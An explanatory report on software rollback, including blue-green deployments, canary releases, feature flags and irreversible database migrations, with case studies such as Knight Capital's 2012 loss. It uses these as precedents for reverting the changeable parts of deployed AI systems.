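# Software rollback and irreversible database migrations as precedents for reverting AI systems

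## What has to be restored when a release is undone?

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version after a change has gone wrong. Restoring the program is usually quick, because the old version is still saved and only has to be started again. Restoring the data is harder. Suppose that on Tuesday morning a web shop releases a new version of its ordering program that stores orders in a new format. By noon customers are complaining about wrong delivery charges, and the shop puts the old version back within a minute. The four hundred orders from that morning are still in the database, but the old version cannot read their format.

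AI systems raise the same difficulty in more places. A company that runs an AI assistant may be able to switch back to last month's model, but doing so won't undo any customer notes the assistant has written, e-mails it has sent or payments it has refunded in the meantime. Software engineers have spent decades working out how to keep releases reversible, and their methods are the obvious precedent for reverting an AI system. How well those methods fit depends on which parts of the system change, and when.

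### Versions and state

A version is a particular edition of a program, and a deployment puts a version into service. State is the information that a system keeps between requests and that affects what it does later, such as the shop's orders and stock counts. Most of it is stored in a database. The database's schema describes its structure, including its tables, their columns, and the kind of value each column can hold. A schema migration changes that structure and often converts the existing data to fit. A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's whole state at one moment.

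The alternative to rolling back is to roll forward, which means leaving the faulty change in place and repairing it with a further change. The shop could correct the delivery charges in the new program and release it again, and the morning's orders would stay readable. Prisma's *Relational Databases*, a guide from a maker of database tools, prefers this course once live code has begun to fill new data structures, since going back can then lose data. (Usage varies: engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, also use "roll-forward" for any ordinary upgrade.)

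A change is backward compatible if the previous version still works after it, including on data written since the change. Before every deployment, AWS teams practice a rollback in a test environment. They install the new version on about half of the machines, then on the rest, and then return all of them to the old version while simulated traffic runs. If no errors appear at any stage, they treat the release as safe to reverse.

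Dan McKinley's essay *You can't have a rollback button* is much more pessimistic. McKinley argues that a running web application has only a current state, with no earlier version to go back to. That state consists of the code and everything it touches: databases, caches (temporary copies kept for speed), users' browsers and other running copies of the program. The essay demonstrates this with a program that fetches a number from a cache. Its successor mistakenly writes the letter x where the number belongs, and crashes. Restoring the original program leaves the x in the cache, so the original now crashes too. The fix is a third program that detects the bad value and fetches the number again from the database. McKinley adds that a prominent rollback button encourages developers to take foolish risks, because they believe they can reverse any mistake.

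The AWS procedure assumes that both versions work as intended and tests for problems in moving between them. It suggests that a rehearsed rollback can be safe, and to that extent McKinley overstates the case. But McKinley's example is a bug that ruins data. Bugs are a common reason for rolling back, and a compatibility test doesn't protect against damage that nobody foresaw.

### Three meanings of "undo"

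Someone who asks to undo a release may want the old program back, the old data back, or the state that would have existed without the mistake. These three differ widely, as the shop's morning shows.

Restoring the old program gives the shop Monday's behaviour from noon onwards and does nothing for the four hundred orders.

Restoring the old data means loading a snapshot from before the release. Monday's program can then read everything in the database, but the four hundred orders are lost, even though the customers have paid for them. Maintainers of large systems still recommend this when the alternative is worse. OpenStack's *No More Downward SQL Schema Migrations*, a proposal from an open-source cloud-computing project, called for removing the tools that convert a database back to an earlier schema, because such conversions can leave the data inconsistent or broken. It advises operators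 to restore a known-good copy instead. The manual for MySQL, a widely used database program, directs users to a backup from before the upgrade when an older server will not start on a newer server's data.

The remaining aim, and the most ambitious, is to reach the state the system would now be in if the mistake had never happened. For the shop, that means four hundred readable orders with the right delivery charges. No snapshot contains that state, because it never existed, so someone has to compute it. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail store that could do this. The store recorded users' requests, such as to deliver or delete a message, separately from the results. After a fault, the operator restored a snapshot, repaired the software, and had the system carry out the recorded requests again. This preserved users' work since the snapshot and processed it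 with the repaired software.

Even this kind of undo cannot reverse effects outside the system. If the repair is a stricter spam filter, a message that someone has already read may disappear from the mailbox when the requests run again. Because the reading cannot be undone, Brown and Patterson treat such contradictions as something to manage, with a compensating step where needed.

The lecture slide *Undo for Sysadmin* lists three cases that call for undo, which happen to match these aims. An administrator who has deleted files with a mistyped command wants the old data back. One who reverses an upgrade "without losing user data" wants the old program with the current data. One who wishes a virus filter had been running since last week wants to change what happened. According to the slide, periodic snapshots alone only let an administrator go back.

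### The parts of an AI system that can change

Suppose the shop now adds an AI assistant that answers customers and can issue refunds. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce text. The assistant has at least seven parts that can change.

| Part | What it is | Example of a change | When it usually changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model that training sets and that determine its behaviour | The developer trains the model to write better Portuguese | When the developer releases a new version |
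| Adapter | A small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour; removing it leaves the original weights untouched | The shop trains one on its old letters to get its house style | When the operator trains or swaps one |
| Optimizer state | Running averages and counters that the training algorithm keeps beside the weights | A training step adjusts the averages | During training only |
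| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation | The shop adds a line that permits refunds up to €50 | When the operator edits it |
| External memory | Notes and records outside the weights that the system writes and later reads | The assistant notes that a customer is allergic to wool | During use |
| Search index | A searchable collection of documents from which the system fetches passages | The shop adds its new returns policy | When someone adds or removes a document |
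| Outside world | Whatever the system's actions have altered beyond its own files | The assistant refunds a payment | During use |

The text of the current conversation also affects what the model writes, but the model normally stops using it when the session ends, unless the system saves it.

A model's weights usually stay fixed while it serves users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, with any later update as a separate step. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. When Anthropic's assistant Claude seems to remember a user, the information comes from a separate database. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, found that no laboratory had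 yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a brain does.

Adapters usually stay fixed during use too. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note that a cook can peel off a cookbook without changing the printed recipe. Optimizer state isn't used to answer users, but it matters to a developer who wants to resume training from a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights, and only some checkpoints include optimizer state.

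Composer, a coding model made by the code-editor company Cursor, is a partial exception to the rule that weights don't change with use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains the model on users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's work with the current checkpoint, converts the reactions into a training signal, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result for serious regressions before deploying it. One round takes about five hours. Between updates, users work with a fixed checkpoint, which the company can copy and keep.

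Memory differs because it is meant to change with use. *PromptPET* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the systems that now retain information between sessions, and describes how ChatGPT builds a developing profile of each user. Some of these systems let users export stored memories to another company's product, so when a provider restores last week's memory, a copy of this week's may still exist elsewhere.

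Coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks by reading files and running commands, vary considerably in what they keep between tasks. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of such agents' source code, lists five that carry no learning from one task to the next, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. But Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions and consolidates them, and OpenCode saves every message and tool output in a database. An operator who reverts SWE-agent therefore has little accumulated memory to deal with, while one who reverts OpenCode must also decide what to do with the saved sessions.

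Memory and the system prompt also overlap. *Inside the Scaffold* describes agents that write memories into a project's files, which the software then loads into the system prompts of later sessions. *Memorix* (2026) distinguishes instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which enter the model's input in full before the agent starts work, from ordinary saved files, which have an effect only if the agent opens them. An operator could therefore restore last month's system prompt word for word and still leave in force instructions that the agent has since written for itself. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts this kind of self-revision as learning, alongside memory and updates to the weights.

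How hard a change is to undo depends partly on where it is stored. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts a harmful document in a search index, which an operator can simply delete, with a harmful pattern in a model's weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of AI systems that keep state over long periods, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) agree about the weights but are less optimistic about the index. By the time someone deletes the document, its content may have passed into saved summaries, cached prompts or a later round of training. Editing one entry is also easier than restoring the whole index to its state on a given date, which the common kinds of index do not support.

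Ding and colleagues also say an operator has to track actions such as a half-finished purchase, even though no record inside the system contains the purchase itself. The shop can restore its own database from a snapshot, but it has no snapshot for restoring the customer's bank account.

There is little research on this. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues catalogued, only 27 offered any mechanism for rollback. Most of the published work has focused on helping systems accumulate and retrieve information, though publications are weak evidence of what companies do privately.

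The parts also come to depend on one another. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) observes that a released checkpoint accumulates test results, safety reviews and stored computations that all refer to those exact weights. Restoring last month's weights while keeping this month's memory and system prompt may produce a combination nobody has tested, as when Monday's ordering program had to handle Tuesday's orders. For each part, an operator needs to know whether an earlier copy was saved, whether the other parts can still work with it, and what would be lost by restoring it.

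## How do blue-green deployments, canary releases and feature flags make a release reversible?

Engineers make a release reversible mainly by keeping the old version ready to run while the new one is in use. Blue-green deployment moves all users to a second copy of the system and can move them all back. A canary release moves only a small share of users at first. A feature flag keeps old and new code inside one program, and a setting switches between them.

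### Blue-green deployment

Martin Fowler outlined the procedure in *Blue Green Deployment* (2010). The team maintains two production environments, each able to serve real users, and keeps them as similar as possible. If the blue environment is live, the team installs the new version in the green one and runs its final tests there. It then switches the router so that all incoming requests go to green. Blue stays idle with the old version still installed, so if something goes wrong, the team can switch the router back. Otherwise, the team prepares the next release in blue.

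Fowler adds that a standby system for emergencies needs the same mechanism, so every release also tests disaster recovery. The main drawback is the extra hardware. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to trying out new versions on live traffic, blue-green deployment uses twice the resources of a traditional deployment.

Switching back restores the old program almost at once, but Fowler points out that the team must still deal with the transactions that blue missed while green was live. If the web shop had given each environment its own database, Tuesday morning's four hundred orders would be only in green's, and after the switch back the staff would be working from a database without them.

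The first of Fowler's two remedies is to feed transactions to both environments, so that blue's data stays up to date while green is live. Fowler says only that this may be possible, depending on the design. If both of the shop's environments processed an order in full, the customer would pay twice, so one of them has to record the order without charging the card or sending a confirmation. (Google similarly warns that testing a billing system with artificial traffic might charge real customers.) The two databases may also end up with different data. Blue would have calculated the correct delivery charges while green was collecting the wrong ones, so after the switch back the shop's records would no longer match what its customers had paid.

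The other remedy is a read-only trial. The team puts the application into read-only mode before the switch, runs the new version like that for a while, and then allows changes again. A fault during the trial can't damage stored data, so the team can switch back without losing anything. But the shop can't take orders during the trial, and the code that saves orders isn't tested live until afterwards.

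Some teams avoid missed transactions by having both environments use the same database. Blue must then be able to read whatever green has written, which the shop's old program could not do. Fowler advises changing the schema first, in a separate deployment, to a form that both versions can use.

### Canary releases

A blue-green switch exposes every user to the new version at once, whereas a canary release starts with a few. As Danilo Sato explains in *Canary Release* (2014), the team first installs the new version on some machines that serve no users, then routes a few users there and adds more machines and users as its confidence grows. The first users may be a random sample, the company's own employees, or customers in one region. If a problem appears, the team routes them back to the old version, which is still serving everyone else.

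Google treats the canary as an experiment, with the rest of the service as a control group. Its guide works through the arithmetic using a deliberately broken web service that fails 20% of requests. If the team releases this version to everyone, 20% of all requests fail. If it sends the version only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

The damage from a faulty release is proportional to the canary's share of traffic, assuming that the load is even and that the team notices the fault as quickly as it would in a full release. A team that watches only the service as a whole may take longer to notice, because an extra 1% of errors may look like ordinary noise. Google therefore counts errors separately for each version, which makes the canary's 20% failure rate easy to see beside the control group's.

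A larger or longer canary gives better evidence but does more harm if the release is bad. A handful of requests reveals little about a service used in many different ways. Slowdowns often appear only under heavy load, so a canary run when traffic is low may miss them. But a team that releases twenty times a day can't watch each version for a week. Google advises against running several canaries at once, since their effects can overlap. It suggests starting with a very small group and checking for obvious trouble, such as crashes, before moving to a larger group and subtler measurements.

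Google recommends judging a canary by a few measurements, perhaps a dozen at most, that reflect what users experience. For a web service, failed requests and response times are good choices, while processor use is a poor one because it can rise without users noticing. Each measurement also has to cover a period no longer than the trial. A team that judges a 30-minute canary by the number of errors in the past hour may blame the new version for a fault that occurred before the trial began.

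Google considers it risky to replace the control group with a comparison of the service before and after the release, because so much else changes with time. After a Monday release, for example, the team might be comparing a working day with a weekend. A blue-green switch has this weakness because it leaves nobody on the old version for comparison. Teams can avoid this problem by splitting traffic between blue and green for a while, which turns the switch into a canary release.

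Some evidence suggests that canaries work. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe the system Google built to make these comparisons automatically. It evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, needs at least five minutes of data for each, and returns a pass or fail. By their analysis, it has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to require a formal review, and groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more such reviews. Those groups may differ in other ways, and Davidovič and Beyer admit they struggled to put a value on outages that never happened. They report that users sometimes ignored a failing result and released a broken version anyway. Because the system learns what counts as normal from past releases, a team that keeps retrying a bad release can eventually get it through.

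A canary can reveal a fault only if the faulty code runs during the trial. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new check to the software that enforces usage limits across its cloud services. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) excerpts, the company released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran because only a particular kind of policy change would trigger it. On 12 June a policy change with blank fields entered the database and, unlike the code, spread around the world within seconds. The software then crashed in region after region. Google (2025) reports that the incident lasted three hours and that most regions recovered within two.

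Canaries also leave data behind. Take an invented example: a service writes 1,000 records a minute, and a 5% canary runs for 30 minutes before the team withdraws it. By then the withdrawn version has written

1,000 × 0.05 × 30 = 1,500 records.

A full release would have written 30,000 records in the same time, so the canary has made the clean-up twenty times smaller. But routing users back to the old version doesn't change the 1,500 records the canary wrote, and somebody still has to find and check them. This is easier if the team assigned whole customers to the canary, because the records then belong to a known 5% of customers. If the team assigned each request at random, the records may be scattered across almost all customers' accounts. AWS engineers store a format version number with their data, which helps them find the affected records when the new release has changed the format.

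The 1,500 may also underestimate the damage. Google notes that canary and control often share data stores, so a misbehaving canary can harm the control group. If the old version reads a wrong price from one of those records and uses it in an invoice, that invoice is also wrong, even though the canary did not write it. Google's error calculation does not cover such damage. It counts failed requests, and a footnote explicitly excludes incidents such as data leaks.

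### Feature flags

A feature flag is a setting that a program checks while it runs to decide which code to use. The shop could have released its ordering program with both the old and new delivery-charge calculations, and a flag to choose between them. When the complaints arrived, the shop could have turned the flag off and used the old calculation from the next order onward, without reinstalling the program or losing the release's other improvements.

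Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, divides flags into four kinds according to their purpose.

| Kind of flag | What it is for | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Hiding a feature that is unfinished or not yet announced | A week or two, sometimes longer |
| Experiment | Giving groups of users different versions and comparing what they do | Hours or weeks |
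| Ops | Letting operators disable a feature that causes trouble | Usually short, though a few "kill switches" stay almost indefinitely |
| Permissioning | Restricting a feature to certain users, such as paying customers | Possibly years |

Teams can also use feature flags to run a canary release. In Hodgson's example, a team turns a feature on for a random 1% of users and keeps the same users in that group throughout.

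How quickly a team can turn off a feature with a flag depends on where it stores the flag's setting. Operators need to change an ops flag immediately, so they usually keep it in a database or similar service that the running program reads. For flags that don't need this speed, Hodgson prefers to store the setting with the program's source code, where it goes through the same tests as any other change. Turning off such a flag requires a new deployment.

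Each flag gives the team two paths to maintain and test. Ten independent flags produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. In practice most flags don't affect one another, and Fowler suggests in *Feature Flag* (2010) that two test runs are usually enough for release flags: one with the settings the team expects to use in the next release, and one with everything on. Hodgson would also test the fallback, in which the flags for the new features are off. That extra run is the important one for a team that hopes to reverse a release, because without it the team has never tried turning the features off in the current program.

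Fowler regards release flags as a last resort, to use only when a team can't divide a feature into small, safe releases or delay adding the button that leads to it. Fowler also urges teams to remove the flags once a feature is stable. Some teams schedule the removal when they create the flag, and others give the flag an expiry date. Removing a flag and the old code behind it means the team can no longer switch back quickly. But even if the team keeps them, the old code may no longer work after a few years because the rest of the program keeps changing.

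A kill switch can also fail. On 5 December 2025 engineers at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, used one to disable an internal testing tool. Cloudflare (2025) explained that they had often used this switch, but never on that type of rule, and that doing so triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The new setting reached the whole network within seconds. The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes, until the engineers' reversal took full effect. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the company's response, which it completed in 2026. Cloudflare now releases most settings gradually, including flags like this one, and automatically reverses those that cause trouble. As a result, a kill switch loses some of the speed that makes it attractive.

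Turning a flag off doesn't change data the feature has already written. Suppose the shop introduces loyalty points behind a flag, finds a fault after one morning, and turns the flag off. Customers who earned points that morning still have a balance in the database, though they can no longer see it. If the shop turns the feature on again a week later, the old balances reappear without any points for purchases made during that week.

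### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The American stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it reused a flag in a release, missed a server when deploying it and then tried to roll it back. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

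Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the markets. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, so if it ran, it would keep sending smaller orders to the market.

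In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the code to its servers in stages over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. An order with the flag set would now activate the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

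Knight copied the code in stages, which resembled a canary release, but this could not have tested the new feature on live orders because the exchange's program didn't begin until 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails offered one more chance to catch the mistake, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

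When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth sent out a stream of unwanted ones. In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the press release by the SEC (2013). In the SEC's order, 4 million is the number of executions (completed trades). The trades involved 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares.

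While this was happening, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was an ordinary rollback of a release that seemed to be causing trouble. But customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set, and on those servers the flag now activated Power Peg. The SEC found that the removal "worsened the problem", but didn't estimate how much of the loss resulted from it.

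The rollback failed because nobody had tested the old code since 2005 and because the meaning of incoming orders had changed, so the old code interpreted them incorrectly. McKinley's cache example involves a similar incompatibility, in which a restored program crashed on a value left behind by its successor. At Knight, the incompatible input came from outside, in customers' orders, so even a perfect copy of July's servers would have been dangerous in August.

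The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the servers could have averted the disaster. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, Varma's commentary on the order, calls the missing check "perhaps" the least serious failure and gives more weight to leaving unused code in place in 2003 and failing to retest it in 2005. Both explanations are right about the morning of 1 August, but Varma's is more relevant to rollback. With a double-check, Knight would have had the new code on all eight servers. If it had later needed to remove that code while flagged orders were still arriving, Power Peg could have started on all eight.

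Knight needed a way to stop SMARS, whichever version was running. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The next day Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had removed the faulty software, but this did not reverse the trades. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of stock in other companies that it didn't own. According to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*, the exchange cancelled trades in only six of roughly 150 stocks, and in those six it cancelled only trades at prices far from the opening price. Knight had to close its remaining positions through further trades, at a loss it first estimated at $440 million.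 Its own buying had driven up many of the prices, and Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, attributes the loss mainly to selling the overpriced shares back for less.

### Why the data stays changed

Blue-green deployments, canary releases and feature flags use a router or a flag to change which code handles the next request. They can therefore restore code quickly and limit the harm a bad version does, but none of them undoes what earlier requests did, including changes to data. A blue-green switch shortens the time users spend on the bad version, a canary reduces the number of users exposed to it, and a flag confines the reversal to one feature.

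In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, AWS engineer Marc Brooker makes the same argument about gradual releases in general. He observes that they reduce the damage from a fault without making the fault less likely. Quick detection and rollback might be all the protection a system needs if it keeps no state, but rollback can't repair state that has been corrupted, lost or leaked. Brooker includes easily overlooked state, such as queued requests and half-finished work. If the new version of the shop's program has queued an order for the warehouse before the switch back, the old version will have to deal with it.

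This can happen without a bug. AWS engineers found that the most common reason they couldn't roll back was a change in the way programs store or exchange data, like the shop's new order format. A canary runs the old and new versions side by side, so problems can start before anyone considers rolling back. AWS gives the example of servers that send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are still working, and a new version that lengthens the interval to ten. When the old servers receive no signal for more than five seconds, they treat the new ones as failed and cut the connection.

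AWS splits such a change across two releases. After the first, every server can read the new format but still writes the old one. The servers start writing the new format with the second release. The team can safely reverse the second release because the previous version reads both formats. It can't then reverse the first as well, because the version before that can't read data written in the new format. AWS teams therefore usually wait a few days between the two releases and check that every server has received the first before starting the second.

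## Why can some database migrations not be undone?

AWS's two-release method works because changing a format leaves all the information in place. Many database migrations do more than change a format. Some destroy information, so nobody can work out what the old data was. Others destroy nothing, but users then save new data that the old structure can't hold. Even if neither has happened, the old program may be unable to read the data until someone converts it back.

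### Migrations that destroy information

Suppose the web shop keeps customers' first and last names in separate columns, and a migration merges them into one.

| First name | Last name | Full name after the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Wei | Chen | Wei Chen |
| Anna Maria | Lopez | Anna Maria Lopez |
| Anna | Maria Lopez | Anna Maria Lopez |

A script can split "Wei Chen" at the space to recover the original first and last names. It can't do this reliably for "Anna Maria Lopez", because the first name could be "Anna" or "Anna Maria". The shop would have to ask the customer. Dropping a column is worse because it deletes the values themselves.

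*Enhanced Inversion of Schema Evolution with Provenance* (Auge, 2022) classifies 15 common schema operations by how much of the original data a reversal can recover. About half can be reversed exactly, including renaming a table, copying a table, and adding a column. Reversing the dropping, merging or splitting of columns usually recovers only part of the original data.

Joining two tables can also lose data. In one of Auge's examples, a list of students contains Alice and Bob, and a list of courses contains two entries for Alice and none for Bob. Joining the lists by name gives two rows, both about Alice. If someone later splits the joined table, the recovered student list won't include Bob.

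Auge proposes using a side table to save whatever the migration would lose, along with a note of which row it came from. For the joined lists, the side table only needs to hold Bob. If a migration replaces a student's scores in two modules with their sum, saving one score is enough, because subtracting it from the sum gives the other. The shop could likewise keep its old last-name column. A migration made up of several operations is only as reversible as the least reversible of them, so a series of renames can't be fully undone if it also drops a column without saving its data.

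### Later writes that the old structure cannot hold

A migration that loses no data can still become irreversible once people use the new structure. Vitess is a system for running large MySQL databases, and its manual page *Revertible migrations* gives the example of a column changed from int to bigint, a type that holds larger whole numbers. Once the column stores a number above 2,147,483,647, the maximum for an ordinary MySQL int, it can't return to int with that number intact.

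| Value | When a user saved it | Does it fit the old column? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,204 | Before the migration | Yes |
| 88,310 | After the migration | Yes |
| 3,000,000,000 | After the migration | No |

An operator could reverse this migration until the last of these values arrived. Removing a rule about data can cause the same problem. If the shop stops requiring a different e-mail address for each account, a married couple may open two accounts with one address, and the shop can't reinstate the rule without changing one of the accounts. According to Vitess, its software can't determine in advance whether a reversal will succeed.

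Auge counts adding a column as exactly reversible, since dropping the new column gives back the original table. Atlas (2024), which makes a migration tool, calls the same reversal destructive because users may have filled the new column by then. Dropping it deletes what they entered, and adding the column again won't restore it. The two disagree only because Auge considers the data that existed when the migration ran, whereas Atlas also considers what users have saved since. An operator considering a rollback has to account for both the original data and the newer data.

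### Formats that the old program cannot read

AWS describes a new version of a program that compresses its data before saving it to disk.

| Record | Which version saved it | Form on disk | Can the old version read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's order | Old | Plain | Yes |
| Tuesday's order | New | Compressed | No |

No data is missing here, and anyone with a decompression program could recover Tuesday's order. The old version fails only because it has no code to decompress it. Similarly, an older version of an AI agent may be unable to read saved notes if their format has changed.

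Such mismatches are a common cause of failed upgrades. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems that run across many machines. About two thirds came from incompatibility between the old and new versions. Of those, 60% involved stored data and the rest involved network messages. The sample comes from public bug reports that mention upgrades, so the proportions may differ for companies' private systems. These failures occurred during upgrades, often because a new version couldn't handle old data, but the same kind of mismatch can block a rollback.

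A format problem can also cause information to be lost. In one case that Zhang and colleagues studied, a new version of the file-storage system HDFS loaded an index of files that an older version had saved. The old format lacked some entries that the new version needed, and the new version left them out when it saved the index in its own format. The next attempt to load that index failed, and all the files were lost.

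### The condition for a lossless reversal

Let *f* be the migration, which turns an old database state *x* into a new state *f*(*x*). A team can reverse the migration without loss under two conditions.

The migration must never turn two different old states into the same new one:

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) only if *x* = *y*.

Mathematicians call such a function injective. It guarantees that some reverse function *g* exists, with *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* for every old state.

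In addition, every later write must have a counterpart in the old structure. If *w* is a write that a user makes to the new database, there must be a change *v* to the old database such that

*w*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*v*(*x*)).

In words, migrating and then making the new write gives the same result as making the old write and then migrating. Applying *g* to both sides gives

*g*(*w*(*f*(*x*))) = *v*(*x*),

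which is the state the old database would have reached if it had stayed in use and the user had made the equivalent change there. The same argument works for a thousand writes, one after another.

Merging the names is not injective, because "Anna Maria" plus "Lopez" and "Anna" plus "Maria Lopez" produce the same merged name. Changing a column from int to bigint is injective, but if the new version saves 3,000,000,000, that value has no counterpart in an int column. Lossless compression satisfies both conditions. In that case *g* is the decompression program, and the only difficulty is that somebody has to run it before the old version starts.

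To promise in advance that a rollback will work, a team needs the condition on later writes to hold for everything the new program lets users do. The rollback itself requires the condition to hold only for what users have done so far, so it may be possible at noon but impossible at one o'clock if a user's write breaks the condition in between.

*Living in Parallel Realities* (Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues, 2016) proves that similar conditions hold for InVerDa, a prototype that lets programs use an old and a new schema on the same data at the same time. In the notation above, the conditions are *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* for all old data and *f*(*g*(*y*)) = *y* for all new data. The second is harder to meet, because *y* can be anything that a user of the new schema has saved. InVerDa meets it by storing in auxiliary tables whatever the ordinary tables would lose.

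Auxiliary tables can't supply a value that nobody recorded. When a developer drops a column, InVerDa therefore requires a rule for calculating the missing value in any row added through the new schema. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a to-do program stores each task with a priority, and a phone app displays only tasks of priority 1. The app's schema has no priority column, but the rule can simply assign priority 1 to any task added in the app. If the shop dropped its customers' dates of birth, no rule could calculate them for customers who signed up afterwards.

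### Expand, migrate, contract

Teams usually keep a migration reversible by leaving the old structure in place until nothing needs it. They first add the new structure beside the old one (expand), then switch their programs to it (migrate), and finally remove the old structure (contract).

Hodgson (2023), in *Expand/Contract*, illustrates the method with a blogging platform. A true-or-false column called `is_published` records whether each post is published. To add posts for paying members only, the platform needs a new column, `pub_state`, whose value can be draft, members or public. One program, the writer, saves posts, and another, the reader, displays them.

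| Step | What the team does | What it can still roll back |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Adds `pub_state`; the writer now fills both columns | The writer, since the reader still relies on `is_published` alone |
| Backfill | Fills in `pub_state` for older posts | The writer, since no program reads `pub_state` yet |
| Migrate | Switches the reader to `pub_state` | The reader, since the writer has kept `is_published` up to date; after that, the writer too |
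| Contract: stop writing | The writer stops filling `is_published` | The writer at once; the reader only after someone fills the gaps in `is_published` |
| Contract: delete | Drops `is_published` | No program that needs `is_published`, until someone rebuilds the column |

The order in which the team reverts the reader and writer matters when going back from the migrate step. If the team restored the old writer while the reader still used `pub_state`, new posts would have nothing in that column.

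Hodgson treats the two contract steps as one stage, but separating them gives a team some time to change its mind. The *Migration Style Guide* for developers of GitLab, a widely used platform for storing and releasing code, allows for this gap by putting clean-up work, such as removing unused columns, into a separate group of migrations. These run independently of the release of new code.

Deleting `is_published` rules out a quick rollback, but it doesn't necessarily destroy information. The backfill turned false into draft and true into public, so the team could rebuild the old column by reversing that rule. This stops working once there is a members-only post, because `is_published` has no suitable value for it. Storing true would make the old code show a paid post to everyone, and storing false would make it hide the post from members who have paid for it.

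The first members-only post may appear before the contract stage, even within minutes of the feature's launch. After that, the old reader would display some posts wrongly if the team returned to it, even though both columns still exist. The team can postpone this problem by using a feature flag to keep the members-only option off until the reader and writer have used the new column without trouble for a while. It should also decide in advance which wrong value the writer will store in the old column for members-only posts. False is probably safer, because wrongly hiding a post is easier to make up for than letting everybody read it.

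Hodgson estimates that the method takes an hour or two, with practice, for a team that can release whenever it likes, and a month or two for one that releases every two weeks. Hodgson has seen several teams struggle to complete the contract stage, because the benefits of the change usually arrive earlier and it is hard to find time for the remaining cleanup. Until a team finishes, it has to maintain both structures. If a team can stop the service, change everything at once and restart, Hodgson recommends considering that option. GitLab's experience suggests that large services seldom need to stop for a migration. For four years its developers could mark a migration as requiring downtime, and none did.

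### Changing a format in two phases

AWS describes a similar sequence of two releases for changing a data format. In its example, a service stores data as XML, and its owners want to switch to JSON, another common text format for structured data. AWS calls the first release the "prepare" phase and the second the "activate" phase.

| Version | Formats it can read | Format it writes | Formats in storage once it has run |
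|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | XML | XML | XML |
| V2 (prepare) | XML and JSON | XML | XML |
| V3 (activate) | XML and JSON | JSON | XML and JSON |

A team can safely return to a version that can read everything now in storage. It can go from V2 back to V1, or from V3 back to V2. But once V3 has written some JSON, the team can no longer safely return to V1, even by going back to V2 first, because the JSON stays in storage and V1 can't read it.

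Activating JSON doesn't convert the older data, so V3 still needs to read XML. AWS removes XML support only after a backfill has rewritten every remaining XML object as JSON. A team could also use a backfill to get back to V1, by returning to V2, rewriting all the JSON objects as XML, and then installing V1. This might take days on a large service, and it would fail if users had saved data in JSON that the XML format couldn't represent.

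A server that misses the first phase will receive data it can't read during the second. AWS warns that many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, so a team may not notice that it missed one, as happened at Knight Capital. During a change to the way servers communicate in DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database, the engineer in charge checked every server at the end of each phase. When the readers and writers are separate services, AWS generally upgrades the readers first and rolls back the writers first.

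Some format changes don't need two phases. If the new version only adds a field to each record, the old version can often ignore that field, but it must keep the field when it saves the record again. Otherwise, an old server that updates a customer's address would also delete the new field. AWS designs its software to preserve unknown fields where feasible, so it can add a field in a single release.

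### Upgrade-downgrade testing

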